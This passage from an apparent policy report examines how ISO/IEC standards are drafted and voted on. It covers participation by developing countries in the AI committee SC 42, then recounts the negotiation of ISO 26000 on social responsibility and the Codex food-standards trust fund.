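The people who write the first draft have the most influence over what a standard contains. The proposal fixes the scope, and the working group then settles the definitions and structure. National bodies appoint the experts, who act in a personal capacity, and employers usually pay for their time. A country with no expert in the group normally sees the text for the first time at the committee stage. It can still send comments, and the committee must answer each one but need not accept any.

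A convenor runs each working group. The committee appoints convenors for terms of up to three years and can renew them without limit. It must now invite other candidates before each renewal, but does not need to hold a ballot if nobody else comes forward.

One national body provides the committee's secretariat, or office. That body must show that it can pay for the work, which rules out many poorer bodies. The secretariat prepares drafts and agendas, collects comments and proposes how the committee should proceed after each round. It also nominates the chair. The directives require the secretariat and the chair to set aside their national positions, but even a secretariat that does so knows before anyone else what the committee will consider and when.

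The chair has no vote, but decides when a draft is ready to leave the committee. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders decide which objections count as sustained opposition. They can record the others in the minutes and proceed, and even sustained opposition is not a veto. A single small country can appeal, but it would struggle to show that it represents an important part of the interests concerned.

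Open conflict rarely reaches a recorded vote. SC 42's members passed 34 resolutions at their plenary in Versailles in October 2024. According to the heading of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), all of them passed unanimously unless the text states otherwise.

### How many countries can block a standard?

A draft passes the enquiry stage if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast, including those from non-P-members, are against. Abstentions do not count. The same rules apply to the final vote, if there is one.

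With 49 P-members, the result depends on who else votes:

| Who votes | Votes against needed to block the draft |
|---|---|
| All 49 P-members, nobody else | 13, because 13 of 49 is 26.5 per cent |
| All 49 P-members, and all 26 O-members in favour | 17, because 32 of 49 P-members in favour is only 65.3 per cent |
| 29 P-members, with 20 abstaining and nobody else voting | 8, because 8 of 29 is 27.6 per cent |

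When only P-members vote, the quarter test is the harder one to pass, and a fairly small group can stop a text. A few votes in favour from other countries can be enough to overcome that group. If 13 of 49 P-members vote against a draft, it fails, but if three national bodies from outside the committee also vote for it, exactly a quarter of the 52 votes are against and it passes.

About a third of SC 42's members come from developing countries. If they made up the same share of P-members, they would have about 16 votes, enough to block a text if only P-members voted. They would fail if 15 national bodies that were not P-members also voted in favour. They would also have to agree among themselves, which the South seldom managed at UNESCO or in Dubai. In 2020, when the committee had 31 P-members, eight votes would have been enough to block a text.

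The directives also limit the reasons for voting against a draft. A national body's "no" vote counts only if the body supports it with technical comments. If the committee's leaders and the national body disagree about whether the comments are technical, the matter goes to ISO's or IEC's technical management board. A delegate could oppose a UNESCO text as a threat to press freedom or a relic of colonialism, but at ISO would need an expert's knowledge to turn that objection into a proposed change to a clause.

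Blocking a standard is also of limited use to a country that wants a different one. To get it, the country must propose a project, persuade two-thirds of the P-members voting, and find at least four other countries willing to supply experts.

### ISO 14000 and the countries that stayed away

ISO set up a committee on environmental management in 1993, a year after the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Canada provided the secretariat, and the drafters took much from a 1992 British standard. In 1996 they completed ISO 14001, the best-known standard in the ISO 14000 series. It requires a company to adopt an environmental policy, commit to obeying the law and preventing pollution, and keep reviewing its performance, but it sets no limits on emissions.

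Few developing countries took part in the drafting. Jennifer Clapp, a Canadian political scientist, argued in 1998 that companies and standards bodies from rich countries had dominated the work. She feared that governments and buyers would treat the result as an international rule that exporters in the South had to meet at their own expense. Riva Krut and Harris Gleckman objected the same year that a standard about management procedures fell short of what governments had promised in Rio.

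Companies in the South used ISO 14001 anyway. By 2022, China had more than half of the world's certificates in ISO's survey, mainly because foreign customers asked for them and a large certification industry grew to supply them. Exporters' need for a certificate is therefore little evidence of whether their country had a fair say in the text. The figures also do not show that the standard harmed exporters. Some manufacturers probably saved energy and materials by following it, and a certificate could help an unknown factory win a contract.

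ISO had long known that participation was uneven. It created a committee on developing country matters, known as DEVCO, in 1961, and since 2005 it has followed a series of five-year action plans. Under these plans, ISO pays for training, sponsors delegates to attend meetings and supports leadership posts shared by developed and developing countries. It also encourages members to form national "mirror committees", where companies, officials and academics agree on the country's position before an international meeting.

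### Why some rich countries do better than others

Political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli explain influence over standards by how countries organise themselves at home. For *The New Global Rulers* (2011), they surveyed companies in the United States and Western Europe about their part in ISO and IEC work. American companies had plenty of money and expertise but reported less influence than European ones.

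Büthe and Mattli attribute the difference to institutions. Most European countries have a single national standards body that gathers industry's views, tells companies early about work in Geneva and speaks for the whole country. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, so its companies often heard about a project late and arrived without an agreed position. Their main conclusion is that money and technical knowledge are necessary but not sufficient, because a country also has to learn of a draft early enough to change it.

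The survey did not cover companies in the South, so it cannot show how much of the gap between rich and poor countries comes from institutions and how much from money. Büthe and Mattli's argument still gives poorer countries some hope, since a good mirror committee costs much less than a national AI industry. But the theory has limits, since the United States holds both the chair and the secretariat of SC 42 despite the fragmented system they describe.

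China has followed the European model, with a single national body and strong direction from the state. It became a permanent member of ISO's governing council in 2008, and in 2015 Zhang Xiaogang, a Chinese steel executive, became ISO's president. The US-China Business Council calculated that China's ISO committee secretariats increased by 73 per cent between 2011 and 2020. China is now the most active participant across ISO and IEC, according to the United States Studies Centre, but Germany still runs more ISO committees.

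China needed a large manufacturing base, state money and about two decades to become that active, and few other developing countries can do the same. China's rise also distorts figures for the South as a whole, because a growing number of posts held by "developing countries" may include many Chinese posts and few African ones.

### Who belongs to SC 42?

SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. By December 2020 it had 31 P-members and 16 O-members, according to its page on the ISO website. By September 2025 it had 75 national bodies in total, about 60 per cent more than in 2020. The figures for 2024 are less certain, because ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) gives 40 P-members in one place and 45 in another. The lower number fits the 15 per cent growth that the committee reported a year later.

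The committee's leaders say that developing countries have remained about a third of its members as membership has grown. In ISO as a whole, developing countries make up roughly three-quarters of the members. The 2025 plan does not say which countries count as developing or how many of them are P-members. If the committee follows the usual United Nations grouping, its third includes China and Singapore, which have little in common with Uganda when it comes to AI.

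Kenya, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo were among the early African P-members. India is by far the most active country in South Asia. None of the officers or project editors that SC 42 has listed came from Latin America.

India's part is well documented because its national body, the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS), published a list of the committee's projects and the Indian experts working on them. According to BIS's *Overview of LITD 30*, from about 2024, India had proposed at least five projects. They covered removing personal details from training data, benchmarking AI systems, assessing their reliability, checking them against their requirements, and the quality of the data that generative AI produces. Indian experts led the drafting as project editors.

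The same list shows how many volunteers drop out. Four Indian experts had offered to help with an amendment on generative AI to the committee's standard on basic terms, but BIS had no further news of their contributions, and one other expert was doing the work. BIS recorded no contributions from the four who had volunteered for the guidance on human oversight of AI. India has one of the world's largest software industries, so smaller countries are likely to find it even harder to keep experts working on a text for three years.

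Nationality can be a poor guide to whose interests an expert knows best. Two of India's five project editors worked for the Indian arms of Intel, an American company, and ABB, a Swiss-Swedish one. Others on the BIS list came from universities or Indian companies such as Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services. When SC 42 began, its American chair, Wael William Diab, worked for the Chinese company Huawei, as the analysts Jeffrey Ding, Paul Triolo and Samm Sacks noted in 2018. The next chair of JTC 1, Laura Lindsay, is Microsoft's national standards officer, according to a training agenda from the American National Standards Institute.

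### Who holds the posts?

The 2025 business plan lists 19 leadership posts in SC 42 and its working groups, including joint groups with other committees.

| Country | Posts | Role |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | Chair; committee manager; convenor for data; co-convenor for financial systems |
| Ireland | 4 | Convenors for foundational standards and for trustworthiness; secretary for trustworthiness; co-convenor for financial systems |
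| Japan | 3 | Convenor and secretary for use cases; convenor for health |
| Britain | 2 | Both co-convenors for testing |
| Australia, France, Italy, Switzerland | 1 each | Convenors or co-convenors of joint groups |
| China | 1 | Convenor for computing methods |
| South Africa | 1 | Co-convenor for language processing |

China and South Africa are the only developing countries that hold any of these posts. The South African co-convenor came through ISO's committee on language and terminology, which shares the co-convenor's group with SC 42. India holds no post, although it has proposed several projects.

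Posts also tend to stay in the same country. The list of past and present officers from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) and the 2025 plan together show that four of SC 42's five main working groups have changed convenors. In three of them, the new convenor came from the same country as the previous one: the United States for data, Japan for use cases and China for computing methods. The post moved from Canada to Ireland in the fourth group, which works on foundational standards and produced ISO/IEC 42001. An Irish convenor has led the fifth group, on trustworthiness, throughout.

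Project editors come from a slightly wider range of countries. In October 2020 the committee reappointed editors for 11 projects. Four were from Britain, two each from Germany and France, and one each from India, Japan and China.

Ireland's four posts suggest that a country does not have to be large to lead. It has about five million people, and three people fill the four posts. Singapore, with about six million, has put forward a standard for testing generative AI. But both countries are rich, have many technology companies and host offices of the largest American ones. Uganda has about eight times as many people as Singapore but far fewer engineers whose employers would pay them to attend.

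ISO gives the end of 2027 as the end of Diab's term as chair, and the directives now limit a chair to nine years in the same committee. ANSI, which runs the secretariat, will nominate a successor, who must be approved by two-thirds of the P-members voting in JTC 1. The 2026 directives encourage but do not require secretariats to look for candidates outside their own country. The policy on paired leadership posts for developed and developing countries has moved from the directives into separate ISO guidance.

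### Who attends?

Membership figures show who may take part in a committee but not who attends its meetings. SC 42 reports that about 250 people attend its plenaries, half of them online, and that more than 800 experts are registered across its groups. Its business plans don't break down either figure by country. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these reports how many Africans attended a given meeting or how often they spoke.

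Announcements by the host countries fill part of the gap. Before the April 2026 plenary in Singapore, EnterpriseSG expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts to attend (*Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026). That would be about half of the 75 bodies that belonged to the committee in September 2025. For the 2025 plenary in New Delhi, Construction World's *India Hosts ISO-IEC Meet, Pushes for Global AI Standards Leadership* reported over 350 experts from 70 countries. The figure of 70 countries probably reflects the committee's total membership, since almost every member would have had to send somebody to reach it.

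JTC 1, the parent committee, does publish who attended its meetings, and attendance can be irregular. It listed 28 P-members at its 2024 meeting in Darwin, Australia (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024), and 25 P-members and one observer, Peru, at its May 2026 meeting in São Paulo (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026), 47 national bodies take part in its work.

Brazil, China, India, Singapore and South Africa attended both the Darwin and São Paulo meetings. Indonesia, Iran, Lebanon and Zimbabwe attended only Darwin, and Nigeria and Saudi Arabia attended only São Paulo. About a dozen European countries attended both, and a few attended only one. A country that misses a meeting can still vote by correspondence, but it cannot take part in the conversations where other delegations settle what they will accept.

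The location of meetings also affects who takes part. Seven of SC 42's first nine in-person plenaries were in rich countries, and the other two were in Beijing and New Delhi. Delegates from Lima or Kampala usually have to pay for a long flight, and many need a visa.

### Is low participation a choice?

Defenders of ISO and IEC can reply that nobody keeps poorer countries out. Any national body can join SC 42, comment and vote on drafts, and follow the plenaries online. A standards agency with a dozen engineers may sensibly assign them to food, cement and electrical safety, which matter more to its exporters and consumers than AI does. Rich countries also skip committees that don't interest them.

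Governments in the South care about AI, but many have chosen to spend on building it rather than on rules for it. According to *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026), Brazil plans to spend about $4.25 billion on AI through 2028, with less than 0.5 per cent going to oversight and governance. India decided to take part in the committees in earnest and soon had projects of its own.

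The reply is less convincing for countries that lack the resources to take part fully. SC 42 had 61 active projects in September 2025. A P-member must vote on each at up to three stages, so it could face as many as 183 ballots over about three years, or more than one a week. The actual number is somewhat lower because technical reports and specifications skip some stages. Each vote requires someone to read a long technical document in English. If a P-member misses a required vote and does not give a satisfactory answer to a reminder within four weeks, ISO and IEC reduce it to an observer, and it must wait a year before it can ask to return.

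ISO's membership rules create some of the barriers. ISO has about 175 members, but only full members have normal voting rights. Correspondent members, such as Angola, attend as observers. Subscriber members, such as Antigua and Barbuda, can follow ISO's work but cannot take part in it. These cheaper categories exist to help small countries, but they leave the countries with the least money without a vote on texts their companies may later have to follow.

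Training can make the necessary knowledge easier to acquire. At the Singapore plenary, EnterpriseSG and another Singaporean agency worked with ANSI to hold a workshop on AI standards for members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. American diplomats spoke at ANSI's course on JTC 1. The hosts of such courses also benefit, because they meet future delegates and can explain their own approach before others do. But the courses don't cover delegates' salaries for the three years that a project lasts.

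The most direct way to learn whether countries stay away by choice or because of cost would be to pay their costs and see who comes. ISO did something close to this when it wrote its guidance on social responsibility in the 2000s, but nobody has yet tried it for AI on a similar scale. So far, the evidence suggests that cost explains most absences among the poorest countries, that priorities explain many among middle-income ones, and that formal exclusion affects a smaller group. Whatever the reason for a country's absence, its companies may still have to follow the standards it did not help to write.

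### Who certifies ISO/IEC 42001?

SC 42's best-known standard, on AI management systems, also involves auditors and accreditation bodies. ISO and IEC do not certify anyone, so the auditors usually work for private firms, known as certification bodies. An accreditation body, typically one per country, checks that these firms are competent. Accreditation bodies recognise one another's approvals, so a customer in one country can trust a certificate from another. In July 2025, SC 42 added a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which sets out what auditors must know about AI.

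Galdon Clavell and Magaard found that almost all of the recognised accreditation bodies working with ISO/IEC 42001 were Northern, along with the firms they accredit and the organisations certified so far. India's accreditation body had only recently begun to adapt its rules. They found very little use of the standard in sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and most of South and South-East Asia.

This matters most to suppliers. A software firm in Nairobi that wants a certificate to help it sell AI to Microsoft may have to pay a foreign auditor. A local auditor may have to apply to a foreign accreditation body before it can offer the service. Each step adds costs for firms that have less money than their competitors in London or Seattle. The fees also stay in the North, as does the experience that would qualify people to revise the standard.

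Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that auditing capacity grows where somebody requires audits and pays for them, and that development banks and foundations should make independent evaluation a condition of funding. They work with Eticas, which carries out such audits, so they have an interest in this proposal. But their explanation fits what happened with ISO 14001 in China, where customers demanded certification first and a domestic certification industry followed.

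An ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not test the AI itself, so governments in the South could not learn from more certificates whether a system works for their own populations. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than 20 independent audits and assessments published over the past decade on AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and South-East Asia. One of those audits examined a Brazilian system that predicts which hospital patients will get worse, and found gaps in the protection of patients' data.

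Southern companies with foreign customers are already buying certificates. Infosys, an Indian software company whose employees helped draft several of SC 42's texts, obtained one for ISO/IEC 42001 in 2024. Its auditor was TÜV India, which belongs to a German group.

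## How did ISO agree on a worldwide meaning of "social responsibility"?

Between 2005 and 2010, several hundred managers, officials, trade unionists, campaigners and consultants wrote ISO 26000, a guide to "social responsibility" intended for organisations everywhere. It is the closest precedent for a worldwide agreement on a phrase such as "responsible AI". Governments, companies and unions had argued for decades about much of what it covers.

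ISO 26000 defines social responsibility as an organisation's responsibility for the effects of its decisions and activities on society and the environment. A socially responsible organisation behaves openly and ethically, contributes to sustainable development, takes account of the people it affects, obeys the law and acts consistently with international norms of behaviour. The longest part of the 106-page text gives advice on seven subjects: organisational governance, human rights, labour, the environment, fair operating practices, consumers and the local community.

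### Dropping the word "corporate"

ISO's committee on consumer policy published a report on standards for *corporate* social responsibility in 2002. The next year ISO appointed an advisory group from industry, standards bodies, universities, unions and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). According to Ward's *The ISO 26000 International Guidance Standard on Social Responsibility* (2011), many people in industry feared that campaigners would use such a standard against companies. The group therefore recommended a standard on "social responsibility" that would apply to any organisation, including charities and town councils. Ward represented an environmental research institute at six of the eight plenary meetings that followed, and does not claim to be neutral.

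The advisory group also wanted ISO to acknowledge that it had no authority to set social obligations that properly belonged to governments, and to avoid questions that only politics could settle. It asked ISO to ensure that developing countries could participate meaningfully. At a conference in June 2004, some delegates from those countries declared their support for a standard. Their support seems to have been critical in building a consensus to go ahead.

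ISO's members approved the project in January 2005, before drafting began. The proposal they voted on left ISO no means of enforcing the standard, because it ruled out certification and required the drafters to write "should" and never "shall", the word that marks a requirement in ISO standards.

### Twinning, six groups and travel money

The national standards bodies of Brazil and Sweden shared the secretariat. Jorge Cajazeira, a Brazilian, chaired the working group, and Staffan Söderberg, a Swede, was vice-chair from the second meeting. Both worked for companies. ISO called pairing somebody from a developed country with somebody from a developing one "twinning". *Developing the future ISO SR 26000 Standard* (2007), by SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, reports that ISO did this for all the leadership posts.

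ISO also divided the participants into six stakeholder groups: consumers, government, industry, labour, NGOs, and a mixed group of consultants, academics and standards bodies. Each country could send up to six experts, ideally one from each group. The working group's guidance, ISO (2005), applied the same categories to observers and national mirror committees as far as possible. A task group raised donations to help balance attendance between regions and stakeholder groups, which gave people such as union officials and campaigners from poor countries some chance of having their travel paid for.

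A country still had only one vote, so its six experts had to agree on how to use it. Sandra Atler, a lawyer who took part as a Swedish NGO expert, calls the result a "double consensus" of countries and stakeholders. Atler (2011), *The Impact of the United Nations Secretary-General's Special Representative*, describes this as the main strength of the finished text, although experts' loyalties to their country and their stakeholder group sometimes conflicted.

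The first meeting, in Salvador, Brazil, in March 2005, was chaotic, and the more than 200 experts there spent much of it arguing about procedure. In November 2007 the working group handed the drafting to a task force of 24, chaired by Jonathon Hanks, a South African consultant. Each stakeholder group sent two experts, one from a developed country and one from a developing country (ISO, 2008). The task force had a lot of work, since one version of the fourth working draft drew about 5,200 comments.

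Small groups settled most disputes and then brought their wording to the full meeting. Ward noticed that people who had argued over a text in a small group, once until after two in the morning, tended to defend it in front of everyone else.

### Who came

The first meeting drew experts from 43 countries, 21 of them developing (ISO, 2005). By the end, 99 countries had joined, 69 of them developing, according to ISO's announcement as reprinted in Duurzaam Ondernemen's *ISO 26000 for CSR approved for publication*. The first figure counts countries present and the second counts countries registered, but developing countries made up 48 of the 56 added. SOMO credits twinning with part of this growth. Nobody can separate the effect of these shared posts from that of travel funding, because ISO introduced them together.

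ISO's secretary-general, Rob Steele, later said that developing countries supplied over 40 per cent of the experts (ISO, 2013). That is a high share for ISO, but developing countries made up about 70 per cent of the countries involved, so their delegations must have been much smaller on average. A small standards body might send one official, while Sweden or Canada could fill all six places.

The official totals also exceed actual attendance. ISHN's *ISO 26000 guidance standard on social responsibility launches November 1* lists 450 experts and 210 observers for the last meeting, but Ward counted about 470 people. English was the only working language. Volunteers translated key documents into five others, but Ward still found the process easier for fluent English speakers. Ward also thought a small number of committed people drove the process.

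### Agreements with the ILO and others

The International Labour Organisation (ILO) signed an agreement with ISO before the working group first met, so the experts had no say in it. ISO promised that the guidance would be fully consistent with international labour standards. The agreement also let the ILO take part in every ISO body dealing with the subject and bring in its member governments, employers and unions.

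The ILO had a practical reason to insist. Janelle Diller, its deputy legal adviser, argues in *Private Standardization in Public International Lawmaking* (Diller, 2012), for example, that a private standard with a lower minimum working age than the treaties would give employers more reason to hire younger children.

In October 2006 the UN Global Compact, under which companies commit to ten principles, obtained a similar agreement and the right to sit on the chair's advisory group. The OECD reached a weaker agreement in May 2008. These agreements limited what the experts could decide, and Ward worried that fixed positions might stifle new ideas. But they kept the North–South argument out of much of the labour text, since almost every government taking part already belonged to the ILO.

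### How the wording changed

| Subject | Earlier draft | Final text, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | March 2008: organisations should support, respect, promote and advance them, with no clear minimum | The minimum is to respect them; anything further is optional |
| Discrimination | 2009: "sexual orientation" among the forbidden grounds | "Personal relationships" instead |
| Precaution, in the environment chapter | 2009: the UN's 1992 wording, extended to doubt about how severe a threat is | The UN's wording, with advice to consider long-term costs and benefits |
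| Precaution, in the consumer chapter | 2009: no condition that measures be "cost-effective" | The same wording as in the environment chapter |
| Cultural and legal differences | 2009: no such advice among the principles | Organisations should consider them, "while being consistent with international norms of behaviour" |

The human rights wording was the easiest to fix because others had already negotiated it. In April 2008 John Ruggie, the UN's special representative on business and human rights, proposed that states have a duty to protect human rights and companies a responsibility to respect them. The UN Human Rights Council unanimously welcomed this. The drafters adopted the distinction within two months, and Atler, who led their human rights group, says it settled several disputes and won the chapter more support.

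### "International norms of behaviour"

The most controversial passage dealt with what an organisation should do where national law is weak or conflicts with international norms, for example if a foreign company runs a factory in a country that bans independent trade unions. Most participants thought the guide would be incomplete without addressing this.

Some experts wanted only to advise organisations to "follow best practice", which would have given them very little guidance. Others wanted to list the norms in existing voluntary codes. Many NGO experts wanted to base the norms on international law. Government experts from the United States and Canada were wary of that, and the Chinese delegation insisted that national law must always prevail.

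The experts reached a fragile agreement in Santiago in September 2008. They defined the norms as expectations that derive from customary international law, generally accepted legal principles, or treaties and agreements that nearly all states recognise. Where a country's law conflicts with these norms, an organisation "should strive to respect such norms to the greatest extent possible". If the conflict is serious, it should review its activities in that country, and it should look for legitimate ways to persuade the authorities to change. The text does not advise anyone to break the law.

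The drafters pointed to agreements that states had already made, so they did not have to choose values themselves. But this made the passage less clear. Ward remarks that nobody without legal training could work out exactly which norms it covers.

China tried again at the last meeting, in Copenhagen in May 2010, proposing a principle of "respect for difference" that would override the principle on international norms. The other experts rejected it but agreed to repeat, in the chapter on principles, the advice in the guide's opening clause to consider legal, cultural, political and economic differences. China's critics could accept this sentence because it also requires consistency with international norms. Ward thinks the compromise may have won China's vote.

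### Sexual orientation

The 2009 draft advised organisations not to discriminate on grounds of sexual orientation. Many national delegations objected, in identical words, that the term "conflicts with religion, national laws and local culture". Bahrain, Iran, Kuwait, Libya, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates voted against the draft, though not all commented on this point.

At the time, more than 70 countries outlawed same-sex relations in some way, and organisations following the guide were also meant to respect the law. In Copenhagen the experts replaced "sexual orientation" with "personal relationships". The standards bodies of six of the eight governments later voted for the final text, while Iran's abstained and Libya's did not vote. The two sides agreed on the wording but not on its meaning, so an employer in Stockholm can take the new phrase to cover gay employees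 while one in Riyadh can take it to mean something else. The people whom the original wording would have protected lost that explicit protection.

### The precautionary approach

Under the precautionary approach, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against a threat of serious harm. Governments had accepted a version of this at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio. They still disagreed about when it justified restricting trade, as the United States and the European Union did over genetically modified crops.

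The 2009 draft contained two versions of the precautionary principle, and neither matched the Rio Declaration. American officials objected that a private body was rewriting international law. In Copenhagen the experts restored the Rio wording in both chapters, so the consumer representatives had to accept the term "cost-effective". In return, the text advised organisations to weigh a measure's long-term costs and benefits as well as its short-term cost to them.

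The American government expert opposed that addition until the end. The Indian and Canadian experts also disagreed with the text, but chose not to press their objections as sustained opposition under ISO's consensus rule. The working group's leaders declared sufficient consensus and kept the sentence. The only remaining way to oppose it was to vote against the whole standard, much as a diplomat at a treaty conference would have had to accept the result or refuse to sign.

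### The votes

ISO's members voted on successive drafts three times, and the project nearly failed twice.

| | Committee draft, March 2009 | Enquiry draft, February 2010 | Final text, September 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in favour | 46 of 69 | 60 of 78 | 72 of 77 |
| United States | Against | For | Against |
| India | Against | Against | Against |
| Turkey | Against | Against | Against |
| China | Against | Against | For |

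The draft won exactly the two-thirds it needed in the first vote, according to the *Analysis of the voting results, end of March 2009* (2009). Its opponents included Austria, the Netherlands, Mexico, Indonesia, the Philippines and Peru, so the vote did not split along North–South lines. In the second vote, if two supporters had voted against the draft instead, the share against would have exceeded the permitted quarter.

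The final approval rate was 93.5 per cent, which some reports give as 93 and others as 94. Eleven members abstained, including Australia. Pro Bono Australia's *Social Responsibility Standard* describes Australia's abstention as unexplained. The United States, India, Cuba, Turkey and Luxembourg cast the five votes against. Of these, India and the United States left the clearest record of their reasons.

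American objections went well beyond precaution. In May 2008 the US State Department's *Demarche Request* (2008) asked embassies to warn other governments about the draft. The department complained that the drafters presented disputed readings of international law as settled and lacked the expertise and authority to interpret it. It said that in the human rights chapter they had often taken duties that bind governments and replaced "government" with "organization". Officials also feared that another country would write the guide into its regulations and then defend those regulations at the WTO as based on an international standard.

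That complaint about human rights was fair, and the drafters largely addressed it when they adopted Ruggie's distinction. The United States supported the 2010 draft but returned to opposition after losing the argument over precaution in Copenhagen. That loss is the most likely explanation for its final vote.

India worried chiefly about its exporters. It feared that rich countries would use the guide as a trade barrier by imposing new demands on suppliers, according to Reuters Events' *After nearly a decade of wrangling, the ISO 26000 standard*. Indian experts also wanted to delete an annex that listed other codes and initiatives. When the chair would not reopen the question in Copenhagen, India appealed to ISO's management board. ISO declared the standard adopted in September, before the board had ruled.

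Opposition also came from outside governments. The International Organisation of Employers called the draft too long, too dense and difficult for small organisations to use. The environmental group WWF and the British section of Amnesty International left the process before it ended, according to IHRB's *ISO 26000 new standard for human rights*. By contrast, the world's main trade union body had sat on the drafting committee and told its members it was satisfied with the text (ITUC, 2010).

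### The price of agreement

ISO 26000 contains no requirements. Its opening clause states that the standard is not suitable for certification, regulation or contracts, and that any offer to certify an organisation against it would misrepresent its purpose. Industry groups had insisted on these limits, and consultants were advertising ISO 26000 certificates before ISO had published the standard.

The drafters also tried to keep the guide from gaining the force that WTO rules give to international standards. At the Quebec meeting in May 2009, the American and Canadian government experts demanded a clause to that effect, and their Chinese and Indian colleagues shared the concern. Austria and Sweden objected, partly because they were happy for governments to use the guide when buying goods. By the end of the meeting, it was clear there would be no consensus without the clause.

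The published text therefore says that it should not be treated as an "international standard" for WTO purposes. Ward doubts that this settles the matter, since ISO cannot tell the WTO how to interpret WTO agreements. But the United States, Canada, China and India all wanted this exclusion, and each could more easily accept broader language about human rights and the environment once it seemed unlikely to be used against them.

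The guide also costs money, because ISO's council refused to make the final text free, although many participants and several industry groups asked it to. One reseller lists ISO's *Guidance on social responsibility* (2010) at about €261, a considerable sum for a small workshop in Dhaka that wants to know what its foreign customers expect.

### Use since 2010

The uptake of ISO 26000 is harder to measure than that of ISO 14001 because there are no certificates to count. National adoption is one substitute. *ISO*, by the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH), lists Mexico and India among the countries that have adopted the guide, even though India had opposed it in every vote. Europe's standards body adopted it in October 2020. But adoption may mean only that a national body has republished the text, so it is little evidence that any company has changed what it does.

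In ISO's 2014 review of the guide, 20 of the 29 members whose votes counted wanted to leave it unchanged and eight wanted to revise it. *Review of ISO 26000:2010*, a page on a website devoted to the standard, reports that another 82 members could have voted but did not. It argues that their silence does not prove the guide went unused, but its examples, a national version in Nigeria and a popular handbook in Bangladesh, are anecdotal. According to ISO, an international forum on the guide found that the biggest obstacles to using it were lack of awareness, resources and understanding. At least the lack of resources affects poorer countries more.

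FIDH considers the guide too vague to judge its usefulness, and points out that nobody checks whether organisations follow it and nobody hears complaints. American business has come to view it more favourably. In June 2020 seven trade associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce (2020), wrote to oppose a proposal to revise the guide and set up a permanent committee on social responsibility. One of them, the United States Council for International Business (USCIB), called the 2010 text a valuable resource and said the proposal would undo a consensus that took five years to negotiate. Companies had good reason to prefer a text that nobody could audit. The 2010 wording is still in force, and ISO has been conducting a periodic review of it since October 2024.

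### Did poorer countries change the text?

China, India and the Gulf states clearly influenced the guide. Without them it would probably have kept the term "sexual orientation", included less about cultural difference and perhaps had no clause on the WTO. The guide also advises large buyers to consider how their purchasing decisions affect others and to share the costs of responsible practice fairly along the supply chain. This addresses a concern that several developing countries had raised.

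Most of these changes came from governments, and several made the guide less demanding. Other people from the South wanted a more demanding guide. Ward recalls that some experts from less democratic countries hoped it would help them press their own governments for better policies. The stakeholder groups gave such experts seats they would not have had at UNESCO, where only governments voted.

The best study of influence, *Stakeholders' Influence and Contribution to Social Standards Development* (Balzarova and Castka, 2012), compares stakeholder groups rather than countries. It found no significant difference between groups in the share of their comments on the drafts that the drafters accepted. Industry still had the most influence because it sent the most comments. If the same holds for countries, a comment from a small African state would have been as likely to be accepted as one from Germany,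 but the African delegation would have had far fewer people to write comments. Twinning gave the South half of the leading posts but not half of the staff, so it could not make up that difference.

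## Which institutional designs won acceptance from North and South?

For ISO 26000, ISO introduced paired leadership posts, travel funding and stakeholder seats together. Other international bodies have tried these measures separately or in different combinations. Their records allow a rough comparison of who takes part under each design, how each body reaches decisions and whether anyone uses the results.

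### Codex: paying for delegates

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO) founded the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1963 to write food standards. Its 189 members are governments and the European Union. They work through committees on subjects such as hygiene, labelling and pesticide residues. A draft usually goes out to members twice for written comments before the full commission adopts it. The commission seeks consensus, and delegates who stay silent count as accepting the text.

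Codex standards are voluntary, but since 1995 a WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health has made them the benchmark for national rules. A government that sets a stricter limit may have to defend it with scientific evidence. Poorer countries often copy Codex texts word for word into their own law, according to *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health* (Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024).

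In 2003 FAO and WHO launched a trust fund to help about 120 developing countries take part in Codex. Just Food reported that they planned to raise $40 million over 12 years. The fund mostly paid for air fares and living costs. FAO's *Enhancing participation in Codex and IPPC*, written around 2010, sets out the conditions. A government had to rank the meetings it wanted to attend, describe how it would prepare its position, and report back within a month of each meeting. If it sent no reports, the fund ignored its next application. The poorest countries could get seven years of support and richer developing countries three to five, while paying a growing share themselves.

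The share of developing members attending the committees on general subjects rose from about 17 per cent in 2000–03 to between 25 and 27 per cent in 2006–08, while the share of industrialised members stayed between 60 and 70 per cent. Much of the drafting happens in small working groups, and in 2008 fewer than 10 per cent of developing members attended separate working-group meetings, compared with 30 to 45 per cent of industrialised members.

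By about 2010, 23 countries, 16 of them in Latin America, had used up their years of funding. Some then attended less often, which is good evidence that the funding had mattered. Uruguay kept sending people because its national technical laboratory and its meat institute paid for them to go.

By December 2009 the fund had paid for 1,168 participants from 129 countries, but had raised only $9.3 million, less than a quarter of the planned amount, with half its time gone. FAO judged that it had widened attendance, made some progress in helping countries form their own positions, and achieved little in getting them to supply scientific data. Industrialised countries supplied most of the data and experts for the risk assessments on which Codex bases its safety limits. FAO therefore distinguished between making decisions, where developing countries now had the numbers, and "decision shaping", where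 they still played a small part.

A Codex committee agreed in 2010 that the Codex Trust Fund should shift from paying for attendance at meetings to building up national food agencies, according to the University of Reading's *Food Law News* (2010). The fund's second phase, which began in 2016, supported this work through 43 projects in 62 countries. It depended entirely on donors, according to Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Trust Fund*.

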